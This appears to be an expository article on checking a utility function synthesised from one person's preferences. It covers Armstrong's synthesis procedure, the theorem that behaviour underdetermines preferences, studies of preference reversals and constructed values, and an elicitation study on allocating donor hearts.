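# Checking a synthesised utility function when there is no ground truth

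## What preference synthesis produces and what it would mean to check it

Preference synthesis combines the many preferences that one person holds into a single utility function. The proposal comes from research on artificial intelligence, where the designers of a machine that acts on someone's behalf need a usable statement of what that person wants. People cannot simply provide one, because they want conflicting things (to be thin and to eat the cake on the table), change their minds with their mood, and have no view on most of the situations that could arise. A synthesis procedure is a rule that uses these preferences to assign a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers more. The resulting utility function for a person H is written U_H.

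Writers on preference synthesis disagree over whether anything exists before the procedure runs that U_H could be checked against, so it is not obvious what would count as a mistake in U_H.

### Preferences, utilities and weights

Someone prefers one outcome to another when they rank it as better. A utility function expresses such rankings in numbers. Economists once treated utility as a quantity of pleasure that explained what people prefer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, instead took preference as the basic notion and devised tools for representing its strength as utility on an interval scale. On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are conventions, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 for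 three outcomes therefore describe the same preferences as 10, 20 and 40. Somebody has to choose a common unit before adding two sets of utilities.

A partial preference is a person's preference between situations that differ in one respect in their own mental model. Stuart Armstrong, who introduced the term, uses the example in *Partial preferences and models* of someone deciding whether to run or walk. The person may be thinking about their tiredness and future health, or only about getting home in time to meet a friend, and they treat everything else as fixed. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how much they should count, such as a wish to be more generous. A weight is a number for how strongly the person holds either kind of preference.

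### Armstrong's procedure

Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published the procedure in 2019 and explained it that September in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He aimed for an adequate synthesis and denied that any single ideal one exists. He said that any method requires many choices, so he wrote down as many of his own as he could for others to inspect.

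The procedure starts by finding the partial preferences, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. Armstrong had co-written a paper proving that nobody can infer both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from behaviour, because any guess about one depends on an assumption about the other. A man who takes a badly paid job may care little for money, or he may care a lot and have misread the contract. Armstrong therefore proposed looking at people's internal models. He argued that when people lie about what they want, their words diverge from what they are modelling internally, and that the preference lies in the internal model. This is a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as someone's preference that observation alone cannot establish. In practice, the questioner would use what Armstrong calls one-step hypotheticals, short questions that take the person only a little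 way from their present state of mind, because long questioning can create preferences that did not exist before. Neuroscience would have to link the answers to the internal models, and in 2019 Armstrong described this as work still to be done.

This stage produces many small rankings, some of which may be circular. *Toy model piece 1: partial preferences revisited* describes a hypothetical person for whom Australia's cities get nicer as one goes clockwise round the coast.

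The next step is extension. A wish to see a particular film with a particular friend applies to almost no situations, so the procedure groups it with similar preferences about films and company and extends the group to cover every possible situation. The original preference doesn't settle, for example, whether a friend's convincing presence in virtual reality would count as company. Armstrong finds human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He considers only the last problem hard to deal with, and it arises during extension.

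In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong runs the whole procedure on an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs ("bleggs") and red cubes ("rubes") into bins. When purple cubes and purple eggs arrive, the robot's utility function could ignore them, treat a purple cube as a fraction of a rube and scale the reward accordingly, or assign the purple objects to the two bins between the rube bin and the blegg bin. All three options are consistent with everything the robot preferred before. According to Armstrong, which extension is better depends on how a machine-learning system happens to extrapolate, on the designers' default choices, or on the robot's meta-preferences.

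Normalisation then puts the extended preferences on a common scale. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had failed to find a scaling with all the formal properties one would want. He provisionally assigns a utility of 1 to the best possible outcome and 0 to the average outcome.

The procedure then multiplies each preference by its weight and combines them. It adds up preferences about the world, such as a wish for the economy to grow. For preferences about one's own identity, such as a wish to believe only the truth, it uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, because Armstrong thinks they are more fragile and does not want a large gain on one to make up for a severe loss on another.

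*Toy model piece 5: combining partial preferences* gives a more exact version of the combining step. In the simplest case, a partial preference of weight w between two outcomes specifies a gap of w between their utilities. Armstrong defines the energy of a candidate utility function as the sum, over all partial preferences, of the squared difference between the specified gap and the function's actual gap. The synthesis selects the function with the least energy. For example, if one preference puts outcome X above outcome Y by 3 units, another puts Y above X by 1, and d is the final utility of X minus that of Y, then the sum (3 − d)² + (−1 − d)² is smallest at d = 1, so X stays ahead by a smaller margin. But Armstrong also uses weight to measure how much it matters to satisfy the preference at all. If one expresses this by multiplying each square by its weight, the best gap for the same two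 preferences doubles to 2.

The synthesis applies meta-preferences first, although they are described last. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the algorithm as sorting preferences by meta-level, then aggregating them from the top level down and updating the procedure after each level. The sorting robot has a meta-preference that only preferences involving bins should matter. This is stronger than the robot's two preferences about other things, so it reduces their weights to zero. Another meta-preference, that rubes and bleggs should be treated symmetrically, is only strong enough to make the weights for the two nearly equal.

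Meta-preferences can also be about the synthesis itself. The robot's answers vary somewhat with the wording of a question, and it might want the procedure to subtract this spread from each weight as a penalty for uncertainty. Armstrong originally treated rationality as another possible meta-preference of this kind, but in *Toy model #6* he suggested making it an explicit part of how the procedure settles conflicts.

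The robot example shows that someone can carry the steps through to an answer, but it is weak evidence about people. Armstrong invented the robot's preferences, added the noise himself, and assumed that a learning algorithm would recognise it as noise. He says this last step is the part of the exercise that most needs a real system.

### Why a utility function

Human preferences don't have the structure of a utility function, so the choice to synthesise them into one needs a defence. Armstrong's main argument is that a utility function is more stable. Suppose a diner would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for mousse. Most people notice the circle and stop somewhere, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. Preferences without the structure of a utility function change with accidents of circumstance like this, and Armstrong would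 rather hold them fixed. He also expects people who gain more control over their own minds to push themselves towards utility functions anyway, and he mentions investment bankers who have turned themselves, within a range, into maximisers of expected money. A lesser reason is that designers can move a utility function from one agent or situation to another more easily than other kinds of goal.

His interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that the wish not to be pushed around by circumstance is itself a preference, which some people may lack. Armstrong agreed, but replied that a utility function can capture even the opposite preference if its values depend on the order in which things turn up. It can also capture strict rule-following by assigning 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. This reply supports using utility functions, but it also means that U_H's being a utility function is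 no evidence that it is the right one, since utility functions can represent almost any pattern of preference.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to the format on different grounds. It argues that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of human values, and that utility representations neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they share no common scale for trading one against another. Armstrong's point about flexibility does not answer this objection. If a person has no rate of exchange between loyalty and comfort, a synthesis can still produce one, and that number will look the same as numbers that do reflect something in the person.

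### A choice between three jobs

An invented example shows where choices enter the synthesis. A person has three job offers and gives equal weight to two things, income and time with their family.

| Job | Income (thousand a year) | Family time (hours a week) | Income score | Family-time score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| B | 70 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.56 |
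| C | 50 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The procedure uses two partial preferences: more income is better if family time stays the same, and more family time is better if income stays the same. It scores each attribute from 0 for the lowest value on offer to 1 for the highest. Job B's income is halfway between the lowest and highest, so it scores 0.50 for income. Its seven hours of family time are five-eighths of the way from two to ten, so it scores 0.625 for family time. The average of the two scores is 0.5625, which puts B ahead of two jobs that tie at 0.50.

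The person never said that they preferred B, or that going from 50 to 70 thousand is worth as much to them as going from 70 to 90. The second assumption comes from the straight-line scoring, which extended their preference to every income in between. They also didn't choose the scale, which differs from Armstrong's default, and a different scaling can rank another job first.

If the person also has a meta-preference, wishing that money mattered less to them, the procedure changes the weights from 0.5 each to 0.4 for income and 0.6 for family time. Job A's score falls to 0.40, B's rises slightly to 0.575, and C wins with 0.60.

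### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the procedure computed what it was specified to compute. Anyone with the table and the scoring rule can redo the sums for the equally weighted case. If a program printed 0.65 for job B, it would contain a bug, regardless of how the person felt about job B. Verifying a full U_H would be the same kind of task but far larger, because U_H would draw on millions of answers to hypothetical questions, most of which nobody will ever ask.

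Validation is checking whether the procedure was specified to compute the right thing, such as whether equal weights were right and whether the length of the commute should have counted. Suppose the person sees that the procedure favours job B, feels disappointed, and signs the contract for job A. The procedure may have given income too little weight, the person may be making a mistake they will regret, or seeing the numbers may have changed what they wanted. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases, so checking it cannot show which explanation is right. Whether the person "really" prefers B is a question of validation, and every check on a synthesised utility function has to address that question in some form.

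Even in a toy example, a synthesis can follow its formula exactly and still produce values that seem wrong. The sorting robot dislikes seeing a blegg move along the conveyor belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor. Because nothing connects the two categories, Armstrong's formula gives them the same average utility, so a blegg at the end of the belt farthest from the exit scores higher than a blegg on the floor. Armstrong calls these values odd because by common sense they should never be positive, but common sense was not an input to the synthesis. The robot's meta-preference about bins happened to remove the problematic term here, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

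In most of machine learning, researchers can adjust a system, such as one that plays games or labels photographs, and keep the change if its score improves. Armstrong contrasted this with preference synthesis when Perry asked whether his hand-made categories would lose out to sheer computing power, as hand-made knowledge often has elsewhere in the field. He answered that more data cannot show how strongly the synthesis should simplify a person's values, because "there is no ideal outcome to compare with". But when Perry asked whether one could run the synthesis and see if the result was any good, Armstrong said that the work would be very experimental and that people would be checking the outcomes. The two answers are consistent only if a check can be informative without a known correct answer.

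Checks on the synthesised utility function U_H fall into several families. Some use the person's own answers, either testing whether U_H predicts judgements that were not used to construct it or repeating a question to see how steady the answers are. Others alter the input in a known way and test whether the output changes as it should. Another family applies what psychologists call construct validity, testing whether U_H behaves as theory says a measure of preferences should. Some checks set standards for the procedure rather than its output. Others present the finished result to the person, who hears the arguments and then accepts or refuses it, or to an outside judge who can veto it.

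## Three senses in which there is no ground truth

When Armstrong told his interviewer that there is no ideal outcome to compare a synthesis with, he could have meant any of three things. The person might have a definite preference that nobody can observe (hidden preference). Everything anyone could observe might fit several different preferences equally well (underdetermination). Or the person might have no definite preference until the questioning and the synthesis produce one (construction). These claims are easy to confuse, but different checks remain possible under each.

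Two of these senses are illustrated by an old joke about three baseball umpires, which the psychologist Slovic borrows from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first stands for hidden preference, the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them with some error. The third, whose call makes the pitch a strike, stands for construction. The second stands for the view that people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, in which case one could simply ask them.

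Two more umpires can illustrate underdetermination, which the joke leaves out. They watch the same film of a pitch and agree on the ball's path to the millimetre, but they disagree about whether it was a strike because they have different ideas of where the strike zone is. More film would not settle their disagreement.

### Hidden preference

If preferences are hidden, U_H is a measurement of them, which can be right or wrong like a thermometer reading. The man from the previous section who took the badly paid job either cares little for money or misread his contract, and one of these is true even if nobody finds out which.

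On this view, almost every kind of check still provides evidence. Asking a question again gives an estimate of the random error in the answers. Asking it in a different way can expose a bias, as long as the two ways of asking don't share it. If U_H fails to predict judgements that weren't used to build it, that suggests it has missed the preference behind them. The person's acceptance of U_H is also evidence, because they are well placed to judge it, though they can be mistaken. None of these checks is conclusive, because if a person always misdescribes their ambitions in the same flattering way, U_H could pass all of them and still be wrong.

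A nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a mercury thermometer because physicists know how heat expands mercury. This view needs a similar account of how people's wants turn into behaviour, including the ways they fail to get what they want. Armstrong's impossibility result concerns where such an account could come from.

### Underdetermination: planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner p is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases, forgetfulness and weakness of will.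 An observer sees only the person's policy, π. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of planning would behave exactly as this person does.

Suppose someone orders cake whenever a café offers them cake or fruit. At least four pairs are compatible with this.

| Interpretation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How the planner chooses | Result |
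|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Cake |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards | Cake |
| Weak-willed | 0.4 | 1 | Takes the higher reward unless cake is in sight | Cake |

A friend might suggest the last of these. The other three are what Mindermann and Armstrong call degenerate pairs, and anyone can construct them for any policy. The rational pair has a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational pair negates both that reward and that planner. The negative of a planner is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so the two signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The indifferent pair has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores its input and always produces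 the person's policy, π.

For any policy, one can define an indifferent planner, which turns every reward function into that policy. This proves the general theorem that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless because it concerns only the unit and the zero. Some disappears once an observer has watched a rational agent in enough different environments. Ambiguity about rationality does not disappear, and it can lead a machine to serve a person badly. Mindermann and Armstrong adapt a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows on a person's behalf, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The person's behaviour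 cannot rule out any reward function, including that one.

More data doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Every compatible pair predicts all of this behaviour correctly. Talking is also behaviour, so the result covers answers to questions. If the cake-eater says "I love cake", that remark is part of the policy, and an anti-rational pair can account for it too.

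Successful prediction therefore can't show that U_H is right, because it tests U_H only in combination with some account of how the person makes decisions. If the two together predict every held-out judgement, then the negative of U_H and the negative of that account together predict them all too.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. It seems natural to do the same here, and to dismiss the idea that someone who always eats cake hates it and keeps failing to avoid it.

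Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair generates the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs is just the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three come close to this minimum. The anti-rational version of any pair differs from the original by two minus signs, which add almost nothing to its complexity, so simplicity can't distinguish a reasonable reward function from its exact opposite.

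Choosing the simplest pair may even favour the degenerate pairs over the reasonable one. A planner that matched human judgements about rationality would need to include, for instance, how strongly each irrelevant number sways each decision. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reasonable pair has to specify these strengths, but the rational pair can leave them out because it assumes that people wanted to pay exactly what they paid.

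Mindermann and Armstrong prove only part of this argument. They prove that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, and that a pair and its negative are about equally simple, for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The condition on the language is needed because one can always invent a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest name. They conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove this because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. As evidence, they point to how much judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, people within one culture disagree about which answer to a standard puzzle is rational, and the order of the questions can change how someone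 describes their own values. Even if the conjecture were false, a reward function and its negative would still be about equally simple.

### Ways round the theorem

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Mindermann and Armstrong take this as a clue that people must share assumptions about wants and mistakes that they did not learn by observation alone. These are the normative assumptions of the previous section. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They hope that a small set of such assumptions, with enough data, would make it possible to infer the rest.

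A discussion under *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal presentation of the theorem, contains a good example of such an assumption. A reader imagines a toddler with a cupcake and a cricket in front of them, who eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth repetition, the toddler reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people learn, so that the options they come to choose more often are the ones they prefer, the toddler prefers cupcakes. This is much weaker than assuming the toddler is rational, and most people would accept it. But it would also count a growing addiction as a growing preference, so the assumption is substantial and may need exceptions.

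*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends a more systematic assumption called resource rationality, which treats much apparently irrational behaviour as a sensible use of limited time and computing power. For example, someone might stick to a habit to save the effort of planning. An observer who expects errors of this kind can give more weight to decisions that the person thought about for longer, and would consider it very unlikely that a planner always picks the worst option. The paper suggests that this may avoid the problem that defeats simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong had already considered a related idea, treating biases as optimal for the environments in which humans evolved. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it equates human goals with those of evolution. Resource rationality doesn't obviously require equating the two, but it is still a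 normative assumption, because observers who adopt it have to take a forgiving view of what people are trying to do.

Armstrong's own response to the theorem is to look at the mental models in which people compare situations, instead of relying on behaviour. Two people who behave identically in every circumstance could then have different preferences, because different things go on inside them. This escapes the theorem as stated, but someone still has to decide which internal features count as preferences. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* has an example in which the observer knows the whole mechanism and still has to make that decision. An agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a different button. With exactly the same algorithm, the switch could be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from tedious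 social obligations, or a change in what the agent enjoys.

One reader replied that the question doesn't apply to something so simple, just as it makes no sense to ask what a retractable pen wants. The reader suggested that a reward function belongs to an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the one that scores best, as a chess program does. The post's author answered that their forthcoming solution uses this idea, which is close to Armstrong's view that preferences are found in models. But chess programs raise the same difficulty, as the author told another reader. If a program goes to great lengths to keep its bishops, it may have the goal of keeping them, or it may have the goal of winning and a bug that overvalues bishops. Reading the code would show where the bishops' value is set, but not whether that value is a mistake. Looking inside a person would presumably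 rule out many strange interpretations, such as the planner that ignores all rewards, but still leave open whether some of what the person seems to value is a goal or a mistake.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows how much an observer can infer by assuming that a decision-maker is rational. It considers someone who repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision without knowing which answer is correct, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good as not treating exactly when q ≥ c, so a doctor who minimises expected loss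 treats everyone whose probability is c or higher, and an observer can find c by seeing where the decisions switch. For example, a doctor who starts treating at 10 per cent regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

Finding c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, needs at most log(2/δ)/(p_c ε) decisions, where p_c measures how often cases close to the threshold occur. If patients' probabilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1, about 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If every case is clear-cut, no number of decisions is enough, because doctors with very different values all treat the certain heart attacks and send the healthy patients home. A synthesis based only on easy questions would have the same problem.

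The doctor doesn't have to be perfectly rational. Laidlaw and Russell can still recover c if the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, as long as the doctor uses the best rule available with that information. Under a further technical condition, they can do so without knowing which information the doctor ignores, although they need to observe many more decisions. But they found that assuming only that the doctor's rule is close to optimal doesn't identify c, even with unlimited data, so the form of irrationality has to be specified.

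Their result doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which excludes a doctor who wants to harm patients but is bad at doing so. They also assume that the doctor minimises expected loss, which they acknowledge people may not do, and that the observer knows how likely each patient is to be having a heart attack. A sceptic who rejected the first assumption could still explain the same 74 decisions by reversing the doctor's preferences and assuming that the doctor acts against them.

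Prediction can rule out any combination of wants and planning that gets the person's behaviour wrong, but because of underdetermination it can't be used to choose between the ones that get it right. Acceptance has the same limit. If a person looks at U_H and says "yes, that's me", the remark is more behaviour, and it supports U_H only if one assumes that what people endorse on reflection is a guide to what they want. Most people would grant that, but the support then comes partly from the assumption. The checks that matter most here are whether the designers have stated and defended their assumptions, and whether U_H changes much when somebody replaces one assumption with another that is just as plausible. An outside judge may also be useful, since a judge brings their own normative assumptions.

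There may still be a fact about what the person wants. The theorem would hold even if the cake-eater really loved cake. The claim that no such fact exists needs different evidence, most of which comes from psychology.

### Construction: when the question changes the answer

Measurement normally satisfies a principle called procedure invariance. Two stones have the same order of weight whether we put them on opposite sides of a balance or weigh them one at a time on a scale. Theories of rational choice assume the same about preferences. If someone would choose one bet over another, they should also put a higher price on it.

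Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this on pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. The experimenters asked 173 students to choose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later, they showed them each bet separately and asked the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

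| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer bet, they usually went on to ask a higher price for the long shot, and 127 of the 173 did so every time. They rated their preferences as just as strong when they reversed them as when they didn't, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

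The reversals do not fit a model in which each student has a real but hidden preference and sometimes slips in reporting it. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested such a model, supposing that a student really prefers the safer bet with probability p, and that random slips affect choices at one rate and prices at another. Fitting it to the table requires p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but that product cannot exceed 0.25. Even at the nearest possible value, p = 0.5, slips would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, whereas one was about fourteen times as common as the other.

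In a further experiment, 14 students played the bets for real money. Each student chose between the bets and priced them three times, and the experimenters reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded an interview with one student who had chosen the safer bet all three times. Yet he had priced that bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Repeating either question to test his reliability would not have revealed the conflict between his choices and his prices.

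The experimenters tried to talk 11 students out of their reversals. Six gave in after a little persuasion. Three more changed their answers after seeing how someone could exploit them. The exploiter sells the student the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safer bet he prefers, buys that back for 400, and can start again with a profit of 150. Two refused to change their answers and insisted these expressed how they really felt. One student explained that the long shot seemed to be worth something different when "it wasn't being compared with something".

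In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas instead of students. They again found reversals, with losing bets as well as winning ones. For one pair of bets, according to Slovic, 87 per cent of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other.

Slovic's explanation is that the form of the answer affects what people attend to. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice has no such starting point, and people give more weight to probabilities. When Slovic and his colleagues replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. The drop fits this explanation, but the remaining reversals suggest that it is incomplete.

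Few reversals come from circular choices like the diner's among three desserts in the previous section. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered people a sum of money between the prices they had put on the two bets, and asked them to choose between the money and each bet. Only 10 per cent of the reversals came from circular choices. In the other 90 per cent, the choices were consistent with each other but disagreed with the prices, usually because people had put a price on the long shot and then preferred a smaller sum to playing it. A synthesis based only on such a person's choices could therefore give a coherent U_H that ranks the safer bet higher, while one based only on their prices could give an equally coherent U_H that ranks the long shot higher.

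Treating the choices as real and the prices as distorted would be a normative assumption. Slovic and his colleagues speak of "overpricing", but he adds that the word doesn't imply that choices show what people truly prefer.

Reversals also occur with things people care about more than bets. When researchers asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives. In another study, 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but then put a higher monetary value on the computer.

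Moral judgements can also reverse depending on how people are asked for them. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 participants on dilemmas in which killing one person saves others. Participants who judged the actions separately thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many people than to kill someone indirectly to save a few. When participants judged the two side by side, the order reversed. Matching, in which participants fill in a missing value to make the two actions equal, also favoured the direct killing more often than choosing or rating did. Some of the studies used both formats with the same people, so the reversals were not merely differences between groups. Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements on the spot.

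That qualification applies to the whole literature. Slovic limits his claim that people construct preferences to matters that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, which leaves out choices like tea or coffee. In 1991 Baruch Fischhoff asked whether there is "anything in there" when researchers elicit people's values. He too thought that the answer depends on the question, because people may have ready-made values on familiar matters and only general principles from which to work out the rest. *Poorly Thought-Out Values* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2019) treats this as a measurement problem, since small changes in wording can have a large effect on what people report when they haven't worked out what they think, and no wording is neutral. Most of the questions that a synthesis has to answer are unfamiliar in this way.

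### Discovery or construction

Economists had good reason to resist these findings, because reversals threaten the idea that people maximise anything. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit them. Slovic reports that they listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments, including weak incentives and the chance that people behave oddly around psychologists. They designed their own experiments to avoid these flaws, but the reversals persisted. Others raised the stakes, put the money on the desk in front of the participants, or let them trade the bets, and still found reversals. Researchers eliminated the reversals in the 1990s, in markets where participants faced the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

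Plott later drew on evidence of this kind to propose the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have consistent preferences but don't know them at first. In an unfamiliar task they respond on impulse, and with practice, feedback and something at stake they find out what they want. The reversals would then be beginners' errors, and preferences would be hidden after all, until experience reveals them.

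The market experiments fit this hypothesis, but they fit construction just as well, so consistency alone is weak evidence of discovery. If a market fines people for being inconsistent, they will learn to be consistent whether or not they had a preference to begin with. Testing whether different kinds of training lead the same person to the same ranking would distinguish the two. They should if preferences are discovered, but if preferences are constructed, they could produce two different rankings, both stable and free of contradictions. The experiment with social security numbers gives some support to construction, because Dan Ariely and his colleagues found that people's prices for different goods were sensibly ordered relative to one another even though an irrelevant number had shifted all of them.

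Plott's hypothesis probably describes some of what people want. Someone who has bought lunch a thousand times has had plenty of practice and feedback, so their settled choices are a better standard for U_H than their first impressions. But nobody gets to choose a career a hundred times with quick feedback, or to practise on the moral dilemmas. For such questions, the hypothesis implies that people have a preference to discover but provides no way to discover it.

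Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anybody thinks, offers a different kind of ground truth. These facts concern what is right, whereas U_H is meant to represent what one person prefers. A realist can accept all of Landy and colleagues' results and conclude that people are unreliable judges of right and wrong. On this view, there is a correct answer about the two killings, and at least one of the response formats leads people away from it. But Armstrong says explicitly that a bigoted or selfish person will have a bigoted or selfish U_H. Moral facts could correct it only through the person's own wish to do what is right, if they have one and it carries enough weight.

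Armstrong describes U_H as something one constructs rather than deduces or discovers. Some realist theories imply that a unique U_H exists, but none of them provides a workable method for finding it, so he considers it dangerous to design a procedure that assumes realism will provide one. He also thinks the disagreement over realism makes little difference at the outset, because people who reject realism usually want to simplify and organise their moral intuitions too.

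A reader of Armstrong's proposal went further and argued that U_H belongs to the machine's model of the person, not to the person. In the reader's view, human beings are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description of what those atoms are doing. Once the designers have chosen a description and a learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the machine to check itself against. Armstrong replied that this was one of his reasons for talking about synthesising U_H instead of learning it. Another participant preferred to say that people have no *consistent* preferences, and that the machine looks for a good approximation to the inconsistent ones.

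The milder wording suits Armstrong's procedure better, because the procedure starts from partial preferences, which he holds exist in people's mental models before anyone combines them. There is a fact about whether someone thinking about a dark alley is afraid of being mugged there, even if a questioner has to be careful not to suggest the fear. U_H can therefore be factually wrong about the partial preferences it combines. But if the person has never weighed that fear against a wish to get home early, there is no independent answer to how much the fear should count against the wish.

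The output can also be wrong relative to the procedure. Armstrong expects that no real machine could compute U_H exactly, so a machine would have to approximate it. Once the procedure is fixed, there is a fact about how close the approximation is to U_H. Checking this is verification, and it doesn't matter here that U_H is constructed.

Construction changes what the other checks mean. If a U_H built from choices fails to predict prices, the failure reveals how much the method of questioning contributed, not that U_H missed an existing preference. If it predicts further choices, it has captured how the person responds to that kind of question. Acceptance and an outside veto no longer detect whether U_H matches the person's preference, but they can help to settle what that preference will be, so it matters a great deal who takes part and how. Slovic therefore relies mainly on the quality of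 the procedure in these cases. He writes that "truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome", and he quotes colleagues who want designers of surveys of public values to work as architects, not archaeologists. The process can still produce a bad result, but nobody could show that by comparing the result with a preference that existed beforehand.

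## Predicting judgements the procedure has not seen

The most common check on a synthesised utility function is whether it predicts answers that were not used to build it. The questioner sets aside some of a person's answers as held-out judgements, fits the function to the rest, and counts how often it ranks the held-out options as the person did. A flexible enough function can reproduce every answer it was fitted to, including mistakes, so only the held-out answers can show that it has captured something more general about the person. Because the check only compares the function with more of the person's answers, it can be used whether preferences are hidden or constructed.

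### Forty questions about donor hearts

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, ran this check on people's views about how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Earlier studies usually asked which of two patients should get an organ, or which attribute of a patient mattered more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse the means of a policy with its ends, so they asked about the results of a whole policy. They used six measures:

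- average life-years gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients whose biology makes them hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels

Each question showed two sets of results, and participants picked one or answered "too close to call". In one question, option B offered 0.7 more life-years per heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities.

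The utility function is a weighted sum of scores from 0 to 1, like the one for the three jobs in the first section. Zilberstein and colleagues chose this linear form partly to keep the number of questions manageable. If they assumed only that more of a good thing is never worse, the number of questions needed to find the best outcome, even for two people, could grow exponentially with the number of measures. That doesn't show that people weigh things linearly, so the held-out questions have to test whether they do.

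The algorithm finds the weights by elimination. In the job example, someone who prefers job B to job C must give income a weight above 0.43, and someone who prefers B to A must give it a weight below 0.56. A good next question splits the remaining range in half. With six measures, each answer rules out part of a larger space of possible weights. After at most 30 such questions, a second stage compares the remaining candidates until the estimate is within 0.05 of the true weights, provided the participant has true weights and answers without error.

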